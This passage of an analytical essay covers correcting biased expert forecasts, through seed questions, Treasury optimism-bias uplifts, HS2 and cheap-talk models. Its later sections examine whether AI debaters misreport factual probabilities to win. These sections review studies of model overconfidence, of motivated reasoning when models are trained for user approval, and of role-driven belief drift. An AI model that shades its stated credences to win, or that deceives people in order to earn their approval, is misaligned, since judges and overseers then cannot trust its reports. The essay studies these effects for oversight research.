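The analyst needs 200 to 300 seeds to be fairly sure that the consultant's figures are too low, and nearly 500 before the whole interval lies above the threshold. Few engineers have reported on that many plants. More common events need fewer seeds. If the consultant gave an average probability of 0.36 to component failures that happened half the time, the shift in log-odds would be the same, and the analyst could detect it with about 50 cases. The analyst would then have to assume that she shades common failures and rare leaks in the same way.

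An analyst learns more from questions about quantities than from yes-or-no questions, because the answers show how far off the expert was. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, used 26 such questions about the number of tracked objects that entered orbit each year. One expert's ranges should have missed two or three of the true values but missed 18, and his median estimates were about 2.5 times too high. The correction widened his next range from 572–865 to 2–1,490. The new range probably reflects his knowledge more accurately, but it gives a decision maker little guidance. Clemen and Lichtendahl also pooled the records of seven experts, which lets an analyst make a provisional correction for someone with no record. A regulator could likewise pool the records of all the engineers who have worked for sponsors.

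### Seeds that carry the same stake

Clemen and Lichtendahl were correcting overconfidence, which an expert is likely to show on any difficult question. An expert shades a probability toward a license only when a license is at stake. An engineer has no reason to shade her answers to seed questions about old plants abroad, so she may score perfectly on them. The analyst would then apply no correction to the probability she did shade. If a good score also gives her more influence over the final probability, the seed questions increase its bias.

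The seeds therefore have to come from cases in which the reporter wanted the same outcome as in the current case. Suppose the consultant's leak probabilities averaged 0.06 in 250 reports for sponsors and 0.14 in 250 reports for residents' groups, and 10% of the plants in each set leaked. Her overall average of 0.10 matches the record exactly, so an analyst who doesn't separate the reports by client will conclude that she is unbiased.

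Even a matched record doesn't prove a motive, because a consultant who knows little about valves could understate leaks without caring who pays her. The correction works either way, as long as whatever caused the old errors is still present.

### The record of similar projects

A ministry without a long record for any one forecaster may still have records of past projects. Reference-class forecasting uses these in place of the project team's own view. The forecaster chooses a group of similar finished projects, measures how far each result differed from its forecast, and places the new project in the distribution of those differences. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the idea in 1979, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its first practical use, on a planned Edinburgh tram line.

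The British government made such adjustments compulsory in 2003. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells officials to raise estimated costs and durations, and lower estimated benefits, by percentages based on their own organization's past errors. Organizations without that evidence can use generic figures from HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*:

| Type of project | Addition to capital cost | Addition to duration |
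|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4–51% | 2–39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3–44% | 1–20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% | 3–25% |
| Equipment and development | 10–200% | 10–54% |

The upper figures are the average past errors in estimates made at the outline business case, an early stage of approval. Officials may reduce them as they deal with particular risks. In a worked example in HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a non-standard project costed at £100 million starts with an addition of £66 million. The planners then spend £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million. This raises the basic cost to £110 million and reduces the addition to £36 million, for a total of £146 million.

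The Department for Transport has its own percentages for typical overruns and benefit shortfalls. According to its *Peer review of optimism bias research report*, researchers at the firm Oxford Global Projects estimated them by comparing results with the forecasts at each stage of approval.

### Whether the uplifts improve forecasts

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 with an earlier review of 50 British public projects. The average cost overrun was 38% in the earlier group and 5% in the later one. Park also looked at 68 American transport projects whose planners had used simulation instead of reference classes:

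| | Britain, with reference classes | United States, without |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 39 | 68 |
| Share that should finish within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Share that did | 62% | 53% |
| Average overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Standard deviation of overruns | 39.7% | 27.2% |

The American budgets were meant to be more cautious, so comparing the two averages understates how well the British projects did. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the American standard, the average British project came in 4.7% under budget, and the difference between the countries was statistically significant.

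The drop from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates the method's effect. The earlier group covered public projects generally, while 35 of the 39 later projects were roads, which overrun less than railways. Park's data also count only cost increases after full design, when much of the cost growth has already happened. American projects overran by less than 8% without the method.

An uplift corrects forecasts on average but does little to improve any single one, since the British overruns ranged from −58% to 176%. A bigger budget also makes an overrun less likely even if the forecast is no better, and Park reports the concern that people spend a generous contingency because it is there.

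Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found generally favorable results for the method, with exceptions. One study followed a Danish megaproject for years and found no improvement in its estimates. Another applied the method to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. The method would have stopped some good dams as well as some bad ones, without improving the economic performance of the whole group. A regulator that adds a safety margin to every leak estimate faces the same trade-off.

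The choice of class also matters. A class of all roads gives plenty of data, but about very different projects, while a class of mountain tunnels in wet rock may have only four members. As with the engineer's list of similar plants, the sponsor should not choose the class.

### When the starting figure is already too low

Researchers disagree about whether reference class forecasting corrects deliberate shading. Kahneman told Park that it does if an independent body carries out the check, because the estimate then rests on results rather than anyone's judgment. Flyvbjerg, who brought the method into planning, expected little from it where political pressure is the main cause of error. Park sides with Kahneman, but the uplift is a percentage of the sponsor's own estimate, so the sponsor still controls one of the two numbers in the calculation.

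The British high-speed railway HS2 shows the problem. According to Stewart's *Major Transport Governance and Assurance Review* (2025), the government set the budget in 2020 by starting from an estimate of £35 billion and using reference classes to set a target of £40 billion and a limit of £45 billion. The project was supposed to have a 50% chance of meeting the target and a 75% chance of staying within the limit. By June 2024, the company building the line estimated the cost at £54–66 billion, also in 2019 prices. Civil Service World's *HS2 reset* gives the figure announced in May 2026 as £87.7–102.7 billion, though in 2025 prices.

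Stewart thinks the chosen probabilities were too low and suggests 70% and 95%. He also reports that the planners had driven down the base costs in the main construction contracts to what people thought was affordable. Budzier (2026), in *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable*, considers this the deeper problem, because a base estimate that has been driven down is still too low after a percentage is added. Budzier runs Oxford Global Projects, which supplied the reference-class analysis for HS2, so he has a reason to blame the base estimate, but Stewart's account of the contracts supports him.

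### Why the reporter anticipates the correction

A sponsor who knows that the Treasury will add 44% can cancel the addition by lowering its estimate by about 31%. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies that warn of this. In 1971, the statistician Leonard Savage raised the same objection to correcting experts. If the expert suspects the correction, he wrote, "you and he may well be on the escalator to perdition." Clemen and Lichtendahl quote him and admit that they have no strong counterargument, though they believe most experts would prefer to be corrected.

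The consultant's case shows how the escalation works. She reports on plants of which 10% leak, and she wants the regulator to believe 0.06. Once the regulator starts multiplying her odds by 1.74, she states 0.035, which it corrects to 0.06. When her record comes to reflect these lower statements, the regulator needs a multiplier of about 3, and she states 0.021. She then goes down to 0.012, and the regulator ends up at 0.06 each time.

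In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled an informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. Each side anticipates how the other will shade the message or correct for the shading. Crawford and Sobel proved that, in equilibrium, the sender effectively reveals only which of several intervals the true value lies in.

Suppose a regulator sets a deposit in proportion to the probability of a leak. The engineer knows the probability *m*, and the regulator knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The regulator wants a deposit *y* as close as possible to *m*, and its loss is (*y* − *m*)². The engineer wants *y* to be five percentage points below *m*, so her loss is (*y* − *m* + 0.05)². Both know about this difference, and she faces no penalty for anything she says.

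An exact report can't survive. If the regulator believed her figures, she would take off five points, and if it added five points back, she would take off ten. A vague report can survive, because changing it would move the deposit too far. Say she reports only an interval, and the regulator sets the deposit at the middle of it. An engineer exactly on the boundary between two intervals must find the two deposits equally good, so the deposit she wants, *m* − 0.05, must lie halfway between them. That works only if the lower interval is 0.2 wider than the upper one. Four intervals would need widths of more than 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1, so there can be at most three:

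| True probability | What she reports | Deposit set for a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.533 | "Low" | 0.267 |
| 0.533 to 0.867 | "Middle" | 0.700 |
| 0.867 to 1 | "High" | 0.933 |

Her bias is only five points, but the regulator's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 13 points. Most of the damage comes from the vagueness. It is also worst at the low end, where she would most like the regulator to believe her. Three messages is the best case, because equilibria with two messages or one also exist. The number of messages grows slowly as the bias shrinks:

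| Known bias | Most messages possible | Regulator's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |

Leak probabilities are unlikely to be spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both sides know that the probability lies between 0 and 0.30, the same bias leaves only two possible messages, "below 0.25" and "above 0.25". The first covers most of the range, so a regulator that hears it still doesn't know whether the probability is above 0.10.

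Real engineers usually can't say whatever they like without consequences. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a second channel in which misreporting carries a penalty, and its model approaches the original as that penalty becomes small. An engineer who is paid for accuracy can lose money by misreporting, and one with a professional reputation can damage it. Records also help if the engineer can withhold them but not forge them, because a regulator that knows she has the inspection reports can take a refusal to show them as bad news. Such penalties may be why British sponsors don't seem to have fully canceled the uplifts, at least on roads.

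The model also assumes that the engineer knows her own bias. A self-persuaded engineer believes her 0.08 and so doesn't adjust it to offset a correction. The regulator can therefore correct her probability from the record, as long as she doesn't learn of the correction and object to it. Payments do little to change her report, though they deter a deliberate misreporter, on whom corrections have little effect.

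### Checking the range between the parties

When the analyst can't correct the figures, it may be enough to check whether the decision changes anywhere between them. The Green Book requires a version of this check, in which officials calculate a switching value for the preferred option. This is the value of an important variable at which the option stops being worth the money. In the Treasury's example, a scheme with an initial cost of £2 million stops being worthwhile at £2.58 million, an increase of 29%. An overrun of 38%, the average in the older British projects, would take the cost past that point.

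In the licensing case, the switching value is the threshold of 0.10:

| Sponsor's engineer | Rival's engineer | Decision between the two figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | License throughout |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | Changes at 0.10 |
| 0.14 | 0.32 | Refuse throughout |

In the first row, even the engineer who wants a refusal gives a figure that supports the license, and in the third, even the sponsor's engineer gives one that supports a refusal. The regulator can act in both cases without knowing how much anyone has shaded, as long as the two engineers have opposite stakes and haven't both overlooked the same flood. A third figure, from similar plants, is useful because it may fall outside the range between the engineers' two figures.

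In the second row, the analyst should report that the decision changes and how much the public would lose from a mistake. If the sponsor's engineer is right, the public loses 2 units from a refusal, and if the rival's engineer is right, it loses 10 from a license. The regulator can use these losses to judge how much to spend on finding out how often the seals fail.

The rival can force this result by stating 0.20 whatever she believes. The regulator should therefore ask each engineer for the evidence behind her figure and leave the figure out of the range if she can't supply any.

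## Whether AI debaters shade their factual credences

When every engineer who knows the plant has a stake in the license, a regulator might ask AI models to argue the case instead. In AI debate, two equally capable models argue opposite sides, usually over several rounds, before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, and others have developed it as a way to supervise AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's underlying assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

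In the licensing case, one copy of a model would argue for the license and another against it, and each would state a probability of a leak to support its argument. If both copies have read the same inspection records and would otherwise state 0.14, the copy arguing for the license does better with the judge by stating 0.08, and its opponent does better by stating 0.20. The judge then gets the same two numbers that the sponsor's engineer and the rival firm's engineer supplied.

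### How a model acquires a stake

A model has no money or property at risk, but it can acquire a stake in two ways. The simpler is a prompt that tells the model which side to argue, an assignment that lasts only until the conversation ends. Nothing happens to the model if it loses, so any shading of its probabilities comes from following the instruction or playing the part.

Training can also lead a debater to shade its credences. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. If a debater gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, training will reinforce whatever tends to win, including a convenient probability that the judge can't check. The effect stays in the parameters and could appear in later conversations, even when nobody has assigned the model a side.

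The distinction between misreporting and self-persuasion also applies to models, if researchers can ask a debater for its credence without the judge or opponent seeing the answer. A debater that states 0.08 in its speech and 0.14 in private is misreporting. One that gives 0.14 before it has a side, then 0.08 both in its speech and in private, has done something like persuading itself. Its private answer may still not reveal everything the model could report, because a model can stay in its role when it answers privately. Answers also vary from run to run, so the credence has to be an average over several runs.

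### What the human evidence predicts

If AI debaters resemble people who argue for a side, four results should follow:

| Result in people | Prediction for AI debaters |
|---|---|
| Debaters' factual beliefs differed by 7.2 points after 15 minutes of preparing a side | Two copies with opposite sides give different probabilities for the same fact before they exchange any arguments |
| An hour of debate closed only about two points of that gap | Most of the gap remains after the closing speeches |
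| A prize ten times as large did not detectably reduce the gap | A small reward for accuracy leaves most of the gap |
| Wishful thinking was stronger when a pattern was harder to see | The gap is close to zero when a document states the probability, and largest when the evidence is ambiguous |

The last prediction matters most for a regulator, because the leak probability of an unbuilt plant is highly ambiguous. A regulator would not need a debate to find a figure already in the inspection records.

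### Where the analogy may fail

Researchers can ask a copy of a model without a side for its credence, then put the same question to two fresh copies with no memory of the first exchange, one arguing for the license and one arguing against it. Schwardmann and his colleagues couldn't do this with people. Because the copies start with the same parameters and evidence, a difference between their average answers can't come from honest disagreement or career choice. Both explanations were hard to rule out for the two engineers.

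Using copies of a model also reduces the sample needed to measure the gap. If a model's answers to one question vary with a standard deviation of 10 points from run to run, 17 runs per side are enough for a 7-point gap to reach twice its standard error. With human debaters, it took about 130 people per side. The 17 runs would cover only one fact, though, so researchers would still need to test many facts to learn whether the gap is general.

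Resetting a model before each debate removes one source of self-persuasion, a history of defending the same position. An engineer may have defended her design for a year, but a reset model has only the current conversation and whatever it retains from training.

Of the two explanations of self-persuasion in people, one-sided preparation applies better to a model that debates in writing. A model's next answer depends on the text it is processing, and after a few speeches much of that text is the model's own case for one side. If one-sided preparation is the main cause of self-persuasion, AI debaters should show at least some side gap.

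The prediction about accuracy rewards is the hardest to transfer. A promise of 50 euros in a prompt pays the model nothing. A reward in training does change its behavior, and the formula for an expert whose gain varies smoothly with her answer shows how large it would have to be. Let a debater earn 1 for a win plus a quadratic score worth at most *M*. If each point by which the pro-license debater lowers its figure adds half a point to its chance of winning, the stated probability *r* that earns the most is

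*r* = *p* − 0.25/*M*.

If a debater's credence *p* is 0.14, its best report is zero when *M* is 1, 0.09 when *M* is 5, and 0.115 when *M* is 10. A report of 0.09 is still low enough for the plant to get its license. The accuracy score therefore has to be worth several times as much as winning before the best report falls on the same side of the threshold as the credence.

### Confidence in winning

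The most detailed experiment on AI debaters' probabilities measured their predictions about the result of the debate. Prasad and Nguyen (2025, *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*) had ten language models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, argue six policy motions adapted from the World Schools Debating Championships. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. The two models wrote each round's speeches at the same time, so neither could see what the other was writing.

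After every speech, each model placed a "bet" from 0 to 100 on its own chance of winning and explained the bet in private notes. The prompt told the models to think of the bets as dollar amounts, but no money or score depended on them. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four settings. In one, different models faced each other. In the other three, a model debated a copy of itself:

| Setting | Average bet after opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
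|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies, told the opponent was equally capable | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies, told the chance of winning was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Copies, able to see each other's bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Only one debater can win, so the two debaters' chances of winning should add up to 100 and the average bet should be 50 in every round. A strong rebuttal can justify a higher bet from one side, but only if the other side lowers its own. Instead, the average rose in all four settings. Even the copies that were told the odds, and repeated them correctly after the opening, were betting seven points above them by the end.

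Motions that favored one side don't explain the excess. The AI judges chose the opposition in about 70% of debates, so well-informed debaters could have bet 70 when arguing for the opposition, but only 30 when arguing for the proposition. Prasad and Nguyen also found that judges disagreed about the same debate and that a single judge sometimes reversed itself, so the experiment can't show which individual bets were too high.

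These bets also give a side gap on the question of who will win. By the end, a copy arguing for the motion gave the proposition a 75.2% chance of winning, and a copy arguing against it gave 24.8%, a gap of about 50 points. The human tournament debaters' gap of 5.9 points isn't comparable, because the question they answered excluded the debate in their own room. A study of American college debaters that Prasad and Nguyen cite is a closer comparison. Those debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average, almost the same as the copies' opening 64.1%, but their answers varied much more than the copies' did.

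One-sided preparation explains the high opening bets better than it explains the rise in confidence. When a model placed its opening bet, it had seen only its own speech. By the second bet it had seen two of its own speeches and one of its opponent's, and by the third, three of its own and two of its opponent's. Its confidence rose even though its share of the speeches fell from 100% to 60%.

The experiment gives little sign that the models bluffed. Copies whose opponents could see their bets gave almost the same figures as copies betting in private. The private notes are harder to interpret because only 40–50% of them contained a number, and where they did, the bet did not match it in 9–20% of cases, depending on the setting. Prasad and Nguyen take this as a reason to doubt that written reasoning reveals how a model arrives at its answer.

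Two changes to the prompt slowed the rise in the models' bets, but neither brought the bets down to 50. When told to think about why the opponent could win, the models raised their average bet only from 67.0 to 70.1. When told that their opponent was highly skilled, though it was really another copy of the same model, they raised it by 6.7 points.

Confidence in winning differs from credence in a fact. A model could put the probability of a leak at 0.14 throughout the debate and still be 83% confident of persuading the judge to grant the license. The two measures also diverged among experienced human debaters. The experiment included no motion-specific question with a checkable answer. Developers have since replaced all ten models with more capable ones, so even the confidence figures may no longer hold.

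### Rising confidence without a side

Confidence also rises when models have no side to defend. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that when groups of models deliberated toward an answer, their stated confidence rose by 5.5 points if the final answer was right and by 10.5 points if it was wrong. Confidence in the wrong answers ended near 90%.

Two other experiments fit this pattern. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a model's confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with its confidence in the first round and at only 0.10 with whether it was correct. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the model Ministral reported an average confidence of 98.1% on hard arithmetic problems while getting 14.4% of them right. Another model, Qwen, was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when it revised its work alone,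 but only 1.4 points more confident after debating.

Prasad and Nguyen had no group of models that followed the debate without a side, so some of the ten-point rise in confidence in their experiment may come from the long conversation and not from the assignment. That part would be a cognitive bias and would raise both debaters' confidence whichever side they had. The difference between the two sides' probabilities for a fact is easier to interpret. If both copies answer the same question about a leak, a general tendency to give higher numbers raises both answers and cancels out of the difference.

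That advantage disappears if researchers ask each debater about its own side's version of the fact. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. They did this for 60 short scenarios and scored each pair of answers as

P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

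Fourteen models had positive average scores, up to 16.6, and Cho and Koshiyama describe these models as optimistic. But the score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so a model scores 10 whether it gives 70 for success and 40 for failure or the reverse. The score shows whether a model gives high or low numbers to whatever the question names, but it can't by itself show that the model favors good outcomes.

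That finding is still useful for measuring debaters. GPT-5.4 scored 10.0, so if one copy gave the probability of a leak and another gave the probability of no leak, the two answers could add up to 10 points more or less than 100 even though neither copy had a side. The bets in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment take the same form, since each model gave the probability that it would win. This inconsistency could explain part of the excess over 100, but the copies' bets added up to 128 after the opening and 150 at the end, an excess well beyond any score in Cho and Koshiyama's list.

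When a scenario stated the probability, such as "the acceptance rate is 25%", all the models repeated it and the score was zero. Prasad and Nguyen's copies did much the same when told that their odds were 50%. Both results fit the prediction that the gap will be smallest on facts the record already states. However, Cho and Koshiyama assigned no sides, so they couldn't measure the gap.

### Arguing against a prior view

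Carro and colleagues ran one of the few debate experiments that measured the debaters' views before they had a side. They put 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, asking each model each question five times. They treated a model's most common answer as its prior view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145.

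Before a debate, researchers told one model about the judge and asked which side it preferred to defend. They wrote the judge's description to conflict with the model's prior view. For example, if the model had put duty first, the judge might be a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favor, but they rarely abandoned their prior view when they had no description of the judge.

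The models may have kept their prior views when choosing a side this way, since they were deciding what to argue. Still, the result shows that being asked to persuade someone, with no training reward attached, was enough to change which position a model would defend in public.

The judge in the actual debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, played no such character and had instructions to be objective. Each model argued both sides of every question in debates of three short speeches per side. All four models earned higher persuasiveness ratings, similar to chess ratings, when they argued for their prior view. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it usually rated the one against that model's prior view as clearer and more relevant.

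The persuasive advantage may not come from the debater's belief. In debates with simultaneous speeches, the judge picked the same side of a question regardless of who argued for it in 84.5% of judgments. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior views mattered a great deal. Language models learn from similar text and often share moral opinions, so a debater that argued for its own view often argued for the judge's view too. Having every model argue both sides controls for differences in skill, but not for this overlap.

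*The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) gives partial support from a different design, in which the researchers wrote beliefs into the models' prompts. Models were more persuasive when they argued for a belief they had been given, and more so when the belief was stronger. But these beliefs also act as instructions about how to talk, so the models may have argued more forcefully because the prompt described a strong conviction.

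### Whether training to win would move credences

If a model argues better for what it believes, training it to win debates could change its beliefs. In some training debates, a debater's credence will happen to lean toward its assigned side. If those debaters win more often, training reinforces whatever in the parameters produced the leaning. After many rounds, the model's credence would lean toward whichever side it was assigned.

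The result from Carro and colleagues does not by itself show that training debaters to win would shade their credences. Belief would also have to cause the extra wins, and training would have to find no easier route to them. GPT-5 judged the arguments for the unfavored side clearer and more relevant, which suggests that there may be an easier route. Like a good lawyer, a model could learn to argue any side fluently while its private answer stays at 0.14. The smaller factual gap among successful human debaters also counts against the idea that debaters must believe their side to win.

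Training could also shift a credence without creating a side gap. Arguing both sides equally often gives a model no consistent push toward 0.08 or 0.20, but a judge who tends to favor licenses could. The pro-license side would win more debates, and the model may come to give a lower probability of a leak whether or not it has a side. Both copies could then be wrong by the same amount. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the model's answers before and after training, or check them against real leaks.

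No published experiment appears to have measured a debater's factual credences before and after training to win. Some related training results make a change plausible. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes models trained to earn users' approval. In their written reasoning, the models justified whatever behavior the training had rewarded, sometimes by misreading the situation. The paper calls this motivated reasoning but cautions that examples of what the models wrote don't support firm conclusions about how they actually reasoned.

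Cho and Koshiyama found that ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can change a model's stated probabilities substantially. They compared each of 11 models with its earlier version. One version of Qwen went from a score of +16.1 to −0.1, and a small Llama model went from −6.4 to +18.7. Nobody had trained either model to favor success or failure. If training for helpfulness can shift scores by 16 to 25 points, training to win arguments could probably shift them too, although the direction is hard to predict.

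The same training can also reward accuracy. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, with separate weights on being right and on being well calibrated. Those models were cooperating on an answer, so they never had to choose between winning and being accurate.

### What a role does to the evidence

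A debater could shade its credence by keeping different evidence in different roles, even if it weighs evidence the same way in each. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models summarize 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court as a judge, as a prosecutor, as an attorney for one of the parties, or with no role. They used other models to count how many of the relevant facts each summary included.

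Summaries written as an attorney left out more facts than those written as a judge or with no role, but their omissions were only slightly one-sided. For criminal cases, the researchers took the share of facts favorable to the defendant that a summary included and subtracted the share of unfavorable facts it included. When GPT-4o counted the facts, the difference was 1.2 percentage points for defense attorneys and 0.1 for prosecutors. When a DeepSeek model counted them, the differences were 4.1 and 1.9. Summaries written with no role had a difference of nearly 5 points, so they favored the defendant more than the defense attorneys' summaries did.

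Three people with Swiss legal training saw a larger effect. They read ten of the cases and judged all of the defense summaries by OpenAI's o1 to be favorable to the defense, compared with fewer than 20% of the prosecutor's. Emphasis and wording may account for more of the slant than the choice of facts does. But the prompts told the attorneys to argue for their client and rebut the other side, so the researchers had asked for much of the slant. The researchers didn't ask the models how likely it was that the defendant had done it.

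In the licensing case, a model preparing the sponsor's argument might summarize 300 pages of inspection records and leave out two cracked seals. If the next step of the debate uses only the summary, the model will give a low probability of a leak because it no longer has the evidence for a higher one. This shading would be unintentional, but it would look like self-persuasion to a judge. The effect should shrink if the model still has the full records when asked for its credence.

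Models can react strongly to a small change in what they read. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence to each scenario, such as that a founder had ten years of experience or that the founder had none. Switching from the favorable to the unfavorable sentence moved GPT-5.4's average estimate by 20.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 25.8. Some of this shift is reasonable, since experience is real evidence. But a debater that has written several favorable paragraphs into its own context may respond to them as if they were new evidence.

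### How positions move over a conversation

Long conversations can also move a model away from the position it defends. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, paired models from different developers and asked each to take a side and convince the other. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety questions, chosen because the models often disagreed about them. The researchers asked for each model's position before and after the exchange, and in separate tests they checked which actions it chose:

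| Model | Changed its stated position after debate | Changed its actions after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |

On a scale from 0 to 100, the average shift away from the model's first answer was between 13 and 29 points. If each model argued for the position it started with, as the choice of topics suggests, this is the opposite of self-persuasion. Unlike the human debaters, GPT-5 would have become less confident in its own side because of its opponent's arguments.

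*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) also found that confidence fell in models that faced repeated attempts to persuade them. Among those that eventually changed their answer, confidence started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fell in each round until the change. These models had not been assigned a side to defend. Being assigned a side might make a model less responsive to its opponent's arguments, which would explain why confidence rose in Prasad and Nguyen's debates but fell here. The two experiments also differ in models, questions and scales, so other explanations are at least as plausible.

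Geng and colleagues' topics were moral and political positions, on which a model can move without being wrong about any fact. The nearest evidence on facts comes from inside a model. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3, an open model from Google, whose internal activations (the numbers it computes while it processes text) they could read. They gave it yes-or-no questions, each with both possible answers, and fitted a simple statistical classifier that predicted from the activations whether an answer was factual. They then scored how well the classifier separated the two answers:

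margin = sum over questions of [score of the factual answer − score of the false answer].

A positive margin means the model represents the true answers as factual, and a negative margin means it represents the false answers as factual. The researchers made the classifier robust by adding to the training data a game in which the model gives the opposite of every real answer. Without that game, the classifier mostly tracked which answer the model was supposed to give.

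Next they replayed conversations to the model. In one, the assistant gradually claimed spiritual knowledge of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it turned negative, meaning the model's internal representation marked the false answers as factual, even though another model had written the script. A science fiction story about similar events, clearly presented as a story, had a much weaker effect.

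Lampinen and colleagues also used a script in which two models argue opposite sides of whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the factuality representations began to oscillate. This suggests that what the model represents as true on a disputed topic can depend on which part of the argument it is processing. If so, a regulator could not avoid a debater's shading by reading its activations, because the activations may also shift with its role.

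The result looks more like self-persuasion than misreporting, since a misreporting model should still represent the true answer internally while it states another. Lampinen and colleagues instead describe the model as playing a role that the conversation suggests. Under both descriptions, the change depends on the context, and a copy of the model that hasn't had the conversation keeps the original representation. The method also only sorts answers into true and false, so it can't show whether a debater's credence for a leak has moved from 0.14 to 0.08. There is also no checkable answer to whether a model is conscious.

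### Models without a side

Some experiments have looked for human-like motivated reasoning in models and not found it. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four studies of American political opinion with ten models. In the original studies, which had 8,558 participants, researchers gave people a reason to reach a particular conclusion. For example, they told some participants that they would later have to justify their party loyalty, which made those participants more likely to agree with their party.

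The models' answers did not follow the human pattern. Pate and colleagues compared the average answers of people and models in each condition using a rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the conditions in the same order. The correlations for individual models ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, none of them strong. Several comparisons were impossible, including all four for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the models declined to give an opinion too often.

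Pate and colleagues call these "base" models, meaning that they had no assigned personality, not that they lacked post-training. A model without a personality has no party, so a reminder about party loyalty doesn't give it a side. Pate and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models did change their answers once researchers gave them a political affiliation or a goal. Their own finding is therefore good evidence that models don't respond to every motivational cue as people do, but it is weak evidence about debaters, because their prompts assign them a side.

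A stake in the outcome also has inconsistent effects. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to divide goods among several people, and in some versions made the model a recipient. Some answers then favored the model's own role, while others sacrificed its interests to benefit someone else. These were judgments about fairness, but they show that a model given an interest will not always pursue it.

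### No direct test so far

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have asked a model for the probability of a checkable fact, assigned it a side at random, and then asked again. Each of the nearest ones lacks at least one of these parts:

| Experiment | Sides | What the researchers measured | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and Nguyen | Assigned | Probability of winning | Only after the model had a side |
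| Carro and colleagues | Assigned or chosen | Moral views and opinions | Only before |
| Geng and colleagues | Two models trying to convince each other | Moral and safety positions | Before and after |
| Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer | Assigned legal roles | Facts included in a summary | After |
| Lampinen and colleagues | A script with two sides | Internal representation of true and false answers | Before and during |
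| Cho and Koshiyama | None | Probabilities of success and failure | – |
| Pate and colleagues | None | Opinions on policy | – |

Newer work on AI debate has mostly looked at the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, gives two debaters opposing statements to defend. It records what the judge believed before the debate and asks the judge to weigh that belief against the arguments. This helps show whether debate corrects a biased judge, but a debater's shaded probability could mislead even an unbiased judge.

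The results of a future test would also depend on how researchers ask for the probabilities. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) found that some models put 30–42% of their answers at the ends of the scale, such as 100%. A debater that already answers 100% can't go higher, so it can't show a side gap in that direction. Asking the models for several candidate estimates at once reduced the share of such answers to about 5%, but it also reduced how far their probabilities moved in response to new information, by 43% in one case and 68% in another. It isn't yet clear whether this made the answers more accurate or only less responsive. A small side gap measured this way could mean that debaters barely shade their credences, or that the method also muted the shading.

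## Getting usable credences from AI debaters

A regulator that lets AI models argue the licensing case can borrow many of the steps analysts use with human experts. One of them works better on models, because a fresh copy can give its credences before it has a side. That makes it possible to get the facts first and argue about values afterwards. Nobody appears to have tried the whole procedure on models, although researchers have tried some steps in another form:

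| Step | Counterpart in human elicitation | Tried on models |
|---|---|---|
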